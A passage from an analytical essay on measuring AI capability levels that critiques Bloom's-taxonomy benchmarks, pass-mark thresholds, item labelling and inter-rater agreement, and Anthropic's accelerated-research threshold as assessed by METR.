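In group A, six of the eight systems fit the scale. The system with 011 has a score of 2, so the scale predicts 110. The system with 001 has a score of 1, so the scale predicts 100. Both predictions are wrong about levels 1 and 3, which makes 4 errors in 24 results. The coefficient of reproducibility is 1 − 4/24, or about 0.83, which is below the customary minimum of 0.90. Group B's coefficient is 1.

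The coefficient needs careful reading because it depends on how the evaluator counts errors. A more lenient method counts the fewest results that would have to change to make every pattern fit. Group A needs only two changes, 011 to 111 and 001 to 000, which gives 0.92 and puts the group above the minimum. The coefficient's baseline is also well above zero. Someone who knew only group A's pass rates and guessed the majority result at each level would get 16 of the 24 results right, or 0.67.

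Test results can mislead in both directions about whether a higher level depends on a lower one. A system that passes the harder test may fail the easier one because it misread the instructions, so the failure should recur on a second test with new questions before anybody treats it as a counterexample. A perfect scale can also arise between unrelated abilities. If larger models are better at everything, an easy spelling test and a hard chess test will form a nearly perfect scale, although chess does not require spelling. Evidence of dependence has to come from changing the lower ability, by training or impairing it, and seeing whether the higher one changes too.

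### Bloom's order in students

Bloom and his colleagues presented their 1956 levels as cumulative. *Empirical Investigations of the Hierarchical Structure of the Taxonomy* (Kreitzer and Madaus, 1994) reviewed tests of this claim and found no consistent support for the full order. The evidence was better for the order of the lower levels than for placing synthesis and evaluation at the top. Madaus, Woods and Nuttall (1973) found that links between levels weakened when the analysis allowed for students' general ability. Some of the apparent order therefore came from strong students doing well at everything, much as large models do.

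Those studies compared the scores of different students. Agarwal (2019), in *Retrieval Practice & Bloom's Taxonomy*, instead tried to change the lower ability. College and middle-school students studied material, then took practice quizzes made up of factual questions, higher-order questions, or a mix of both. On a later test, practice with higher-order or mixed questions had improved the students' answers to higher-order questions, but practice with facts alone had not.

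This is a serious problem for teachers who insist on drilling the facts first. It is weaker evidence against dependence, because the students had all studied the material. They may have needed some knowledge of the facts and already had enough. To disprove strict dependence, an experiment would need students who could answer the higher-order questions without knowing the relevant facts.

### Bloom's order in language models

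*LLMs Meet Bloom's Taxonomy* (Huber and Niklaus, COLING 2025) reviews language-model benchmarks. According to the summary in *DepthCharge* (Sheppert, 2026), the review covered several models on 12 benchmarks and found that performance declined as the levels rose. Few benchmarks tested the highest levels. *DepthCharge* also describes BloomAPR, a test of automated bug repair on which models scored 81 per cent at the remember level and 43 per cent at the apply level, which used slightly altered problems.

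Both results are drops in average scores, so they are compatible with either group in the invented example. The bug-repair drop could also be due to memorisation. If the original bugs were in a model's training data, the model could score well on them by repeating what it saw. The drop would then measure how much memorised answers had inflated the first score, and would be weak evidence about whether applying depends on remembering.

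*Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on questions about Chinese and American planning, using every Bloom level except "create". Average scores did not always fall from one level to the next higher one.

| Level | Average score | What the question asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | 89.6% | The one correct option |
| Understand | 55.3% | Every correct statement in a list |
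| Apply | 76.2% | An answer to a planning scenario |
| Analyse | 81.8% | A verdict on whether a claim is true |
| Evaluate | 37.9% | A missing technical term |

The results for individual models fit Bloom's order even less well. On the American questions, all 25 models scored higher on analyse than on understand. With a pass mark of 60 per cent, 16 would pass analyse but fail understand. The most extreme case was Gemma-7B, which scored 90.0 per cent on analyse and 13.6 per cent on understand.

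Deng and colleagues conclude that planning knowledge does not have the ladder-like structure that Bloom's levels suggest. They think analytical questions let models draw on familiar patterns in thousands of planning documents, while questions that test understanding require knowing the exact relationships between concepts. They report that the uneven pattern remained when they accounted for expert-rated difficulty.

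But the format of the questions changes with the level, and a correction for difficulty cannot separate the effect of format from the effect of level. A model that guesses whether a claim is true has an even chance of being right. If it has to select every correct statement from a list of four, a guess has one chance in fifteen, and if it has to supply a missing term, a guess has almost no chance. The two levels with the lowest averages are the ones where a lucky guess is least likely. The level labels are also uncertain, since Deng and colleagues put one true-or-false item under both "apply" and "analyse".

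To separate the effect of level from that of format, researchers would have to ask questions from every level in the same format. Until somebody does that, the 16 apparent violations may reflect the multiple-selection format more than the models' understanding. Gemma-7B's score of 90 per cent is too high for random guessing, but a model that tends to answer "false" could reach it if most of the claims were false.

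One result looks like a measurement error. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 97.5 per cent on the American remember questions but 40.7 per cent on the Chinese ones. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored 65.4 per cent on the same Chinese questions. Taken at face value, Gemini's scores would mean that it can analyse Chinese planning (84.0 per cent) with little recall of it. Deng and colleagues attribute its weakness on Chinese questions to training data centred on English, but a fault in how the model gave its answers, or in how the software read them, seems at least as likely.

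The dip at understand may also reflect a weakness of small or older models rather than a lasting feature of how language models handle planning. Twenty-two of the 25 models are open models with no more than 32 billion parameters, far behind the strongest systems of late 2026. On the American questions, the average score of all 25 models fell by about 44 points from remember to understand. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell by about 9 points and was above 80 per cent at every level.

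### The order changes with the subject

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STEMVerse*, had far more questions to work with. They gathered 20,374 problems from existing science and mathematics benchmarks and had GPT-4o assign each one a Bloom level, with people checking a tenth of the labels. They then tested 16 Qwen and Llama models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. The scores of one of the strongest, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, were as follows, in per cent:

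| Subject | Remember | Understand | Apply | Analyse | Evaluate | Create |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 79 | 0 | 64 | 39 | 60 | 0 |
| Biology | 42 | 72 | 32 | 61 | 72 | 100 |
| Physics | 53 | 83 | 26 | 39 | 56 | 0 |
| Chemistry | 49 | 92 | 27 | 37 | 60 | 0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models are reliable at the lower levels and degrade at the higher ones, but no row of their results table shows a steady decline. Even the order of apply and analyse varies by subject. All 16 models scored higher on analyse than on apply in biology, physics and chemistry, but all 16 scored higher on apply in mathematics.

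It is more likely that the mix of questions produced these results than that analysing depends on applying in mathematics while applying depends on analysing in chemistry. The mathematics problems range from primary-school word problems to olympiad questions, and GPT-4o may well have labelled many of the easy ones "apply" and many of the hard ones "analyse". Li and colleagues had told it that difficulty is not the same as level. That instruction may have kept it from labelling a question "high" merely because it was hard, but it could not make the questions at each level equally hard.

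Some of the cells also contain too few questions to interpret, even though the whole collection has 20,000 problems. Every model scored 0 on the "understand" questions in mathematics, including models that answered most of the "apply" questions correctly. On the "create" level in biology, every model scored either 0 or 100, as would happen with a single question. All the "evaluate" scores in chemistry are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten questions.

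### Defining a concept and using it

These comparisons are also weak because the questions at different levels are about different things. A model might remember one fact and analyse an unrelated argument, and its scores would not show whether the analysis needed the fact. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* by asking about the same concept in several ways. They asked seven models to define each of 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, then to recognise examples of it, produce an example, and edit a text to make it an example.

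The models gave correct definitions about 94 per cent of the time, but often could not apply the concepts they had defined. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to complete a poem in that scheme. After a correct definition, the failure rate was about 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for producing or editing them, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance.

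Evaluators should therefore not take a good definition as proof that a model can apply the concept. But the result does not count against the dependence claim, which allows a system to pass the lower level and fail the higher. A model that used a concept well but could not define it would contradict the claim. Humans do this with grammar, since most native speakers of English follow rules that they could not state. Mancoridis and colleagues measured failures only where the definition was right, so their failure rate excludes such cases. Sheppert's test would also miss them, because it includes deeper questions only after correct answers.

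Researchers could easily run the experiment in reverse, starting with concepts that a model uses correctly in new examples and then asking it for the definitions. If models almost never used a concept correctly without also defining it correctly, that would be good evidence that using a concept depends on being able to define it, at least for the models and concepts tested.

### Two frameworks that rely on dependence

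Some designers have nevertheless built the dependence claim into their schemes. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, rank four "quotients": general intelligence (IQ), professional skill (PQ), alignment with human preferences (EQ) and value to society (VQ). Under what they call hierarchical capability dependency, each quotient presupposes the ones before it. They derive this from Bloom's levels and from Maslow's hierarchy of human needs, and give a formula for a model's usefulness:

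U = C_IQ × (η_PQ × C_PQ) × (η_EQ × C_EQ) × (η_VQ × C_VQ)

Each C is a score between 0 and 1, and each η is a coefficient for how much of one capability carries over to the next. Wang and colleagues call the formula a conceptual model and acknowledge that nobody has validated the coefficients.

A more basic problem is that the formula contains no hierarchy. The order of the factors in a product makes no difference, so a model with an IQ score of 0.9 and a VQ score of 0.3 gets the same usefulness score as one with those scores reversed. If value to society presupposes intelligence, the second model should be impossible, or at least very unusual. Multiplying the four quotients implies that usefulness needs all of them, but does not imply that any quotient needs another.

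The formula also doesn't support their conclusion that the weakest link determines usefulness. If every η is 1, a model with scores of 0.95, 1, 0.2 and 1 has a usefulness of 0.19. A model that scores 0.6 on everything has a usefulness of about 0.13, although its weakest score is three times as high.

As evidence, Wang and colleagues note that models scoring above 85 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, vary widely in users' ratings and on a test of alignment. This shows that a high IQ score does not guarantee a high EQ score, but a hierarchy isn't needed to explain that. They also take the low average correlation between the four quotients, 0.23, as a sign that they are separate. A low correlation is compatible with a higher level depending on a lower one if many models pass the lower level and fail the higher, but it hardly supports that dependence.

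Wang and colleagues' most relevant evidence is that models with inconsistent results in school mathematics also fail at multi-step medical diagnosis and legal reasoning. If that is right, the models fit the rule, but the paper does not report how many models failed the mathematics or whether any of those passed the diagnosis. Small models may also fail at both simply because they are small. Without such counts, Wang and colleagues are premature in calling a professional test invalid whenever a model falls short on general reasoning.

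Li and colleagues also want evaluators to trace failures at a higher level to their causes lower down, which is difficult. One example in *STEMVerse* is an analyse-level question about which of the four fundamental forces a pure gauge theory can never describe, even approximately. Qwen3-14B argued that gravity is the exception and answered "gravitational", but the answer key gives the weak force. Li and colleagues treat this as a breakdown in reasoning and say that the answer contradicts the model's own argument. But the answer follows from the argument. If the key is right, the model went wrong in a premise, so the higher-level failure looks more like a gap in its knowledge of physics.

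The taxonomy in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, July 2026) defines its layers more carefully. It arranges 14 domains of ability in three layers. The "primitive" layer holds perception, attention and memory. The "constructed" layer holds reasoning, emotion, theory of mind (working out what others believe and want) and two kinds of language ability. The "integrative" layer holds metacognition, planning, creativity, social reasoning, cultural competence and moral reasoning.

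Fang and colleagues based the layers on whether an ability appears early in childhood and on functional support, meaning that people typically draw on one ability when they use another. They gave more weight to functional support when the two kinds of evidence disagreed. Functional support is weaker than dependence because it allows exceptions. Fang and colleagues present the links between abilities as hypotheses and add that they need not hold in the same way for language models.

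They have good reason to be cautious, because they start from a pattern they call ability inversion, in which a model does well on tasks that people find advanced but is unreliable at elementary ones such as counting. In the notation used above, such a model resembles 011 or 001. Either the dependence claim fails for these models, or the tasks that are elementary for people belong on a different level for machines. A designer who accepts the second explanation has to find an order that fits machines and cannot borrow one from child development.

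To show how the taxonomy can organise research, Fang and colleagues used it to classify 15,934 papers about language models. Theory of mind was a main subject of 114 papers, and social reasoning was a main subject of 281. If the topics were unrelated, about two papers would cover both, but 62 did, roughly 31 times as many. Fang and colleagues warn that this overlap is not evidence that one ability depends on the other in language models. Researchers may be following psychologists, who study the two together.

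Their links can at least be tested. One suggested link is that moral reasoning builds on theory of mind, because a fair judgement of an act takes account of what the person believed and intended. A researcher could look for models that distinguish accidental from deliberate harm in unfamiliar stories but fail to work out what the characters in those same stories believe. If several models did so repeatedly, with both kinds of question in the same format, moral reasoning in those models would not depend on theory of mind as the tests measure it. If none did, the researcher could train a model to be worse at inferring beliefs and check whether its moral judgements declined more than its unrelated skills.

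## Where one level ends and the next begins

"Transition" can mean the process that turns one level into the next, or the score required to reach the next level. A medical student becomes a doctor through years of study and practice, and also by passing a final exam. The medical school could raise the pass mark without changing how students learn medicine. Critics of the knowledge pyramid mostly complain that nobody has explained the process. Designers of AI scales seldom need to explain a process, but they have to set a pass mark, and this is harder than it seems.

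### From information to know-how

Adrião and Filho reviewed the criticism of the pyramid in 2021, and DAMA Finland lists the six themes they found. One is that the transitions between layers are unclear. The others are the ranking and the value judgements behind it, the assumption that the layers lead towards a goal, an outdated view of science, an uncritical view of technology, and the neglect of knowledge that does not start from data. DAMA Finland also writes the usual account of the transitions as sums: data + x = information, information + y = knowledge, and knowledge + z = wisdom. Here x, y and z stand for "something more", which most versions of the pyramid explain little further.

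As Frické points out, people can write down some know-how as rules, such as how to solve a quadratic equation or bid at bridge. A beginner cyclist may also learn from a book to lean left in order to turn left, but an experienced rider doesn't search through a list of such rules at every corner. Practice has turned the rule into a skill that the rider can't put into words. Ackoff thought that know-how turns information into instructions, so his account has no place for this familiar kind of know-how, which can't be stated as instructions.

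DAMA Finland extends its table of Covid tests to show how much know-how a table can hold. It adds columns that rate the accuracy and risk of each city's figures, along with rules for travellers, such as treating a trip as risky if the city tests few of its people. The table now contains the traveller's know-how, but DAMA Finland still counts it as data because the additions are only more symbols. A table can hold travel advice in this way, but a column about cornering would not teach anyone to ride a bike.

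Language models complicate the matter because they record know-how as billions of numbers, which developers can copy but nobody can read as statements. Developers also know that training produced this know-how. But training does not supply the missing x, y and z, because broadly the same adjustment of numbers can improve recall, application and evaluation together, and developers have no separate operation that turns one of these into another.

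### The number of layers

Authors have added and removed layers freely. If a distinct process separated each layer from the next, nobody could add a layer without finding another process. Ackoff included understanding, which most later versions omit. Frické reports that Hoppe and colleagues proposed dropping wisdom in 2011 because it was imprecise and a different kind of thing from the rest. In 2015, Pop, Talpos and Prisac preferred a longer list of data, information, messages, learning and advanced knowledge. Ribeiro and dos Santos (2020), in *Isso não é uma pirâmide* ("This is not a pyramid"), reviewed 32 years of research and found versions with three layers and versions with an extra one for intelligence, but very little empirical work on how the layers connect. Finnish speakers use one word, *tieto*, for data, information and knowledge.

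Designers of AI scales have been just as free in choosing their levels. Morris and colleagues define five performance levels above "No AI", while *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) has three levels of AGI, the highest for systems that can improve themselves without human help. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) keeps Morris and colleagues' performance levels but adds an intermediate state between narrow and general systems.

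There is no correct number of levels of degree, just as there is no correct number of grades in an exam. The number chosen still affects which improvements people notice. On the scale of Morris and colleagues, a system that improves from the 55th to the 85th percentile stays "Competent", while one that improves only from the 89th to the 90th becomes "Expert".

### Which people and which tasks

The percentiles in the scale mean little until an evaluator specifies which people a system is being compared with, and on which tasks. Aguilera Briones, who assessed competing definitions of AGI in June 2026, found that the link between percentiles and levels "requires further specification".

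The choice of people to compare an AI system with matters a lot. Suppose 50 of 1,000 adults can translate from Portuguese, ten of them professionally, and the system translates better than 30 of the 50.

| Comparison group | People | Beaten by the system | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 1,000 | 980 (98%) | Expert |
| Adults who can translate | 50 | 30 (60%) | Competent |
| Professional translators | 10 | 2 (20%) | Below Competent |

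Morris and colleagues would use the middle row, since they compare systems only with people who have the skill. But a tester still has to decide how well someone must translate to belong in that row, so the cut-off for systems depends on a cut-off for people. Burnell and colleagues compare systems with adults who have at least a secondary education. Most of these adults could not translate Portuguese at all, so the result would be closer to the top row. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at a "well-educated adult" and scores systems from 0 to 100 per cent, where 100 per cent means AGI.

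Morris and colleagues also do not specify which tasks count or how many a system must pass. They require a general system to reach its level on "most" cognitive tasks, and say that passing the majority of a future benchmark would be enough for practical purposes. Yet they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", which they do not name. A system that reached the Expert level on 60 per cent of tasks would meet the majority standard but not the "very high percentage" one. They call their placement of existing systems approximate, and say that clear classification will need a standard set of tasks.

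Test conditions can change the level too. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because it drew better than most people. They added that it might be only "Competent" in practice, because most users struggled to write prompts that brought out its best work. They also left open whether the people in the comparison may use tools. For a self-driving car, they thought a driver with modern safety aids may be a fairer comparison than one without.

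### How a pass mark creates a jump

Even with the people and tasks settled, a cut-off can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a task has ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. If each step has an independent chance p of being right, the chance of completing the task is p¹⁰.

| Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

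From the top row to the bottom, success per step rises by less than a quarter, while success on the whole task rises more than eightfold. If a level requires success on half of all attempts, a system reaches it when its success per step passes about 0.933. For a similar task with twenty steps, the threshold is about 0.966. The tester therefore moves the boundary by choosing longer or shorter tasks.

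*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the extreme case, a benchmark with only two possible results. A model's hidden score is z = a log s + b, where s is its scale, so every doubling of scale adds the same amount to the score. The benchmark reports 1 when z is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, so it stays at 0 for a long time and then jumps to 1. Any rating scale with levels likewise turns steady change in the underlying score into jumps between levels.

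AI researchers have argued about such leaps for several years. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, such as multi-step reasoning, that were absent in smaller language models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that the three replotted the results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves, though they accepted that some jumps might be real.

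Later studies have found jumps that remain under continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two multiple-choice exams at different points in their training. It tracked accuracy, the probability each model gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the truth. All three began to improve markedly only after the model's training loss, its error in predicting text, fell below a certain point. In small models, *Evidence of Phase Transitions* found simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

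Researchers even disagree about what counts as a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models of increasing size that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. Their "emergence score" is 8.5, the total gain of 85 points divided by the median gain of 10. That is too low to count as emergent under the threshold of Schaeffer and colleagues, although the last gain is 70 points. So whether an ability counts as crossing a boundary suddenly can depend on where researchers set the cut-off. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

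All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the right choice. A customer whose travel booking fails at the ninth step has no ticket, even though the first eight steps succeeded. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the choice of metric is also about what it means to master a task. A sudden jump in completed bookings matters to customers, but it isn't evidence of a sudden change inside the system. Testers who report success per step as well as completed tasks can see the system improving before it reaches the next level.

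### Scores close to the cut-off

Suppose a system outperforms 45 of 50 skilled adults, which puts it at the 90th percentile of that sample and so at the Expert level. If the 50 are a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all skilled adults it would beat is about 79 to 96 per cent, so the system may well be only Competent. Adding more questions to the test would not solve this, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of people.

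A small number of questions causes a similar problem. If the pass mark is 90 per cent, a system that would get 88 per cent of all such questions right will still pass about one time in three on a random set of 100. If its developer runs the test three times, with new questions each time, and reports the best result, the chance of a pass rises to about 70 per cent.

The top of the scale is the hardest part to measure. Morris and colleagues define "Superhuman" as outperforming all humans, but a random sample of 200 people has only an 18 per cent chance of including anyone in the top thousandth. Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile to illustrate a very strong system, partly because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They also list three sources of uncertainty in any estimate: the quality of the tasks, whether the tasks measure the intended faculty, and randomness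 in the system's answers. A confidence interval based on the number of questions does not account for badly chosen tasks.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, includes a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that the speed-up comes from AI automating the research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

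Anthropic had already struggled to show how much AI was speeding up its work. In May, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the company's February risk report, which drew on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

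The question became more public when Anthropic prepared to sell shares and filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October. In an amendment on 2 November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Yang (2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews, Anthropic added that it had not yet found that any current model exceeded the threshold and was still assessing the data. It also said it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight.

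METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) three days later. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. METR had seen internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

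On the same day, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

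On 9 November, Anthropic said in a technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a second amendment to its share filing, the company announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and on how fast its research was advancing overall, not on anything it had seen its current models do. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

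The policy allows Anthropic to decide in this way, because either observing or expecting the acceleration is enough. There is also a good reason to allow it. If p is the probability that a company has really crossed a dangerous threshold, and missing a real crossing would be k times as bad as a false alarm, the company should take precautions whenever p is greater than 1/(k + 1). If a missed crossing is 20 times as bad, the company should act at a probability of just under 5 per cent. Aguilera Briones similarly distinguishes thresholds that trigger protective action, where false positives are reasonable to accept, from thresholds for a public verdict, where they are not.

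METR's central estimate was almost exactly at the policy's cut-off. If half the probability lies above that estimate, the probability p of a doubling is about 50 per cent, which is ample reason to take precautions but not enough to treat the doubling as established. METR's comparison period may also differ from the one in the policy. If AI was already speeding up research considerably by 2025, METR's baseline is too fast and its ratio is too low. If Anthropic sustained a pace faster than that baseline before AI began to help, the ratio is too high.

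A threshold based on expectation gives a lot of power to whoever makes the forecast. Outsiders can't check a company's forecast of its own unreleased models, and another company could make a lower forecast from the same evidence. If METR is right that the July models may have crossed the early warning threshold, Anthropic's warning may also have come nearly four months late.

### When a conventional cut-off is good enough

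Many countries let people vote at 18, although people mature gradually. Election officials need a rule they can apply to everyone, and a clear date is better than arguing about each voter's judgement. AI developers and regulators also have to decide when to add safeguards or delay a release. Morris and colleagues point to the levels of driving automation, which made it easier to discuss policy and progress in self-driving cars. Morris said in the Scientific American article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that people appreciate the AGI levels as "a very practical, empirical definition".

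Such a convention is acceptable if its designers state the criterion, the margin of error and who is responsible for it. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) offers a template for the first two. Each level sets a minimum score for every family of abilities and a limit on how far performance may fall when testers alter the tests. A system that passes only on the original wording of the questions would not reach the level. The AGI levels are less complete because they give percentiles without a list of tasks or a stated margin.

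Responsibility includes deciding who may declare that a system has reached the next level and who may change where that level begins. Aguilera Briones finds that OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision under its safety framework, with advice from an internal group. Anthropic also decides for itself, though it publishes risk reports and a record of policy changes, and has said it wants independent external review. Under a 2025 contract, an outside panel of experts would verify a declaration of AGI, but the public could neither read the whole agreement nor appeal.

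Even a careful revision of a test can make old results hard to use. The second version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that tests how efficiently a system learns new tasks, is much harder than the first. Aguilera Briones praises its designers for announcing and justifying the change, but scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. A system could therefore pass a fixed cut-off on the first version and miss it on the second without having become worse.

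The margin of error is likely to matter more as testing becomes harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Evaluators could report one of three results: below the cut-off, above it, or too close to tell. A safety policy could specify in advance that "too close to tell" counts as a crossing, while a company advertising its model as "Expert" would have to show that the whole margin of error was above the cut-off.

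## How test items are assigned to levels

A model's score at a level defined by a kind of ability, such as "evaluate", is its average over the questions someone assigned to that level. If a third of those questions only require recalling facts, changing the cut-off won't make the score a measure of evaluation.

Designers usually write a rubric that defines each level, and then people or a language model label every question with a level. The designers check how often two labellers agree, then average the tested model's results over all the questions with the same label.

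*Assessment of higher order cognitive skills in undergraduate education* illustrates the labelling with two multiple-choice questions for medical students. One describes an obese girl of 16 with acute pancreatitis and asks for the most likely cause. The researchers put it at level 1 because it tests only recall. The other describes a man of 68 who has had three gallbladder attacks in two years and a heart attack a month ago, and asks for the best treatment. They put it at level 3 because the student has to weigh the options. Both labels are sensible, but they describe how the researchers expect students to reach the answer. A student who never learned the causes of pancreatitis might work one out from the patient's age and weight, and a student who had just revised a similar gallbladder case might remember the treatment.

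Some rubrics assign levels by typical verbs, such as "recall" for the lowest. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *KLEAR*, instead define each level by a criterion. They rate how demanding it is to apply the knowledge a question needs, separately from how specialised that knowledge is. At A0, the fact is the answer. At A1, the question states how the knowledge fits the case. At A2, the test-taker has to judge whether the case meets a rule's condition. At A3, the test-taker has to decide which of several competing rules governs the case. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label 7,340 Korean exam questions this way, and it put 61 per cent at A0.

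### Agreement beyond chance

Two labellers who agree on 70 per cent of the questions may have agreed on many of them by luck. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose one rater labels 60 of 100 questions "remember", 20 "understand" and 20 "apply", and the other uses the same labels 50, 25 and 25 times. If both assigned these labels at random, they would agree on about 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 40 per cent of the questions. If they actually agree on 70 per cent, kappa is 0.30/0.60 = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

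*Performance of the Ebel standard-setting method* follows a common convention in which kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) treats 0.60 as the usual minimum but notes that many texts recommend 0.80. It also describes three language models that agreed on most answers only because they gave nearly every answer the same label. The same can happen with a benchmark made up mostly of recall questions. If two raters each label 95 per cent of the questions "remember", chance agreement is 90.5 per cent, so 91 per cent agreement gives a kappa of only 0.05.

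Careful raters often only come close to the minimum acceptable agreement. In *Distractor Efficiency in an Item Pool for a Statistics Classroom Exam*, two researchers sorted the exam questions with an agreement of 0.67 and settled their disagreements by discussion. Kim and colleagues had two people label 60 questions for application, and their agreement was 0.60 on a version of kappa that penalises small disagreements less than large ones. GPT-5.4's agreement with the same people was only 0.47 when it was given just the question and the correct answer, but 0.69 when it was also given a worked solution. For the knowledge labels, however, adding the solution lowered agreement from 0.67 to 0.56.

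A high kappa is evidence that labellers apply a rule consistently, but the rule may still be bad. If two people both treat the word "explain" as a sign of understanding, they will agree even on questions that a student can answer by repeating the textbook.

### What wrong labels do to the scores

Suppose a model would get 90 per cent of all "remember" questions right and 50 per cent of all "analyse" questions. A benchmark has equally many of each, but a fifth of the questions in each set belong in the other. The model's expected scores are then:

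- remember: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 per cent
- analyse: 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90 = 58 per cent

The gap has shrunk from 40 points to 24. More generally, if a share m of each set belongs in the other, the gap shrinks to (1 − 2m) times its true size. Two raters who each independently misassigned items at that rate would have a kappa of (1 − 2m)², so the measured gap is the true gap times the square root of kappa. At a kappa of 0.60, about 77 per cent of the gap remains. The raters in the example would have a kappa of only 0.36.

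This calculation assumes that the misplaced questions are typical of the level they came from. Wrong labels can also create a gap if raters tend to mistake hard "remember" questions for "analyse" questions, and easy "analyse" questions for "remember" questions. Suppose each level has 100 questions, half easy and half hard, and at both levels a model gets 90 per cent of the easy questions and 50 per cent of the hard ones right. If raters swap 20 hard "remember" questions with 20 easy "analyse" questions, the model scores 78 per cent on the "remember" set and 62 per cent on the "analyse" set. A reader would mistake this 16-point gap for a weakness in analysis.

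### Labels from another course

Teachers have used Bloom's levels for decades, so there are plenty of labelled questions to train automatic classifiers. In *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification*, Faraji, Molavi and colleagues (2026) tested how well such classifiers work on questions from datasets they weren't trained on. They gathered five datasets with a total of 4,179 questions. People wrote the questions in four of the datasets, and language models wrote those in the fifth. The researchers trained two kinds of classifier on one dataset at a time. One was a support vector machine, a statistical method that here used a question's words and gave extra weight to verbs. The other was BERT, a language model that is older and much smaller than those behind today's chatbots.

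Faraji and colleagues scored the classifiers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a level's questions that a classifier finds with the share of its labels that are correct. On held-out questions from their training dataset, the support vector machines scored between 0.68 and 0.82 and the BERT models between 0.76 and 0.91. On the other datasets, the support vector machines' scores fell by an average of 0.25 and the BERT models' by 0.28. The worst case was a BERT model trained on the smallest dataset, which had 126 questions. Its score dropped from 0.76 to 0.31.

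GPT-5's scores varied less, from 0.71 to 0.76 with no examples and from 0.76 to 0.84 when the prompt included examples and verbs that experts had picked from the same dataset. The examples probably helped by showing the model how those particular teachers distinguish the levels.

Faraji and colleagues take the drop as a sign that Bloom labels are subjective and depend on context. That is probably part of the explanation, but the datasets also differ in subject, wording and size, and any of these differences can lower a classifier's accuracy. To isolate disagreement between teachers, researchers would have to ask the teachers who labelled each dataset to label the others' questions. Whatever the cause, a classifier's accuracy within one dataset is poor evidence that it can label a new benchmark.

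### Questions written to order

Instead of sorting existing questions into levels, some designers ask a language model to write new ones at a given level. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Creation*, had six models write 20,700 questions based on existing ones and checked whether the new questions kept the level of the originals. In computer science, only 32 to 58 per cent did. When the level changed, it most often rose by two or more levels.

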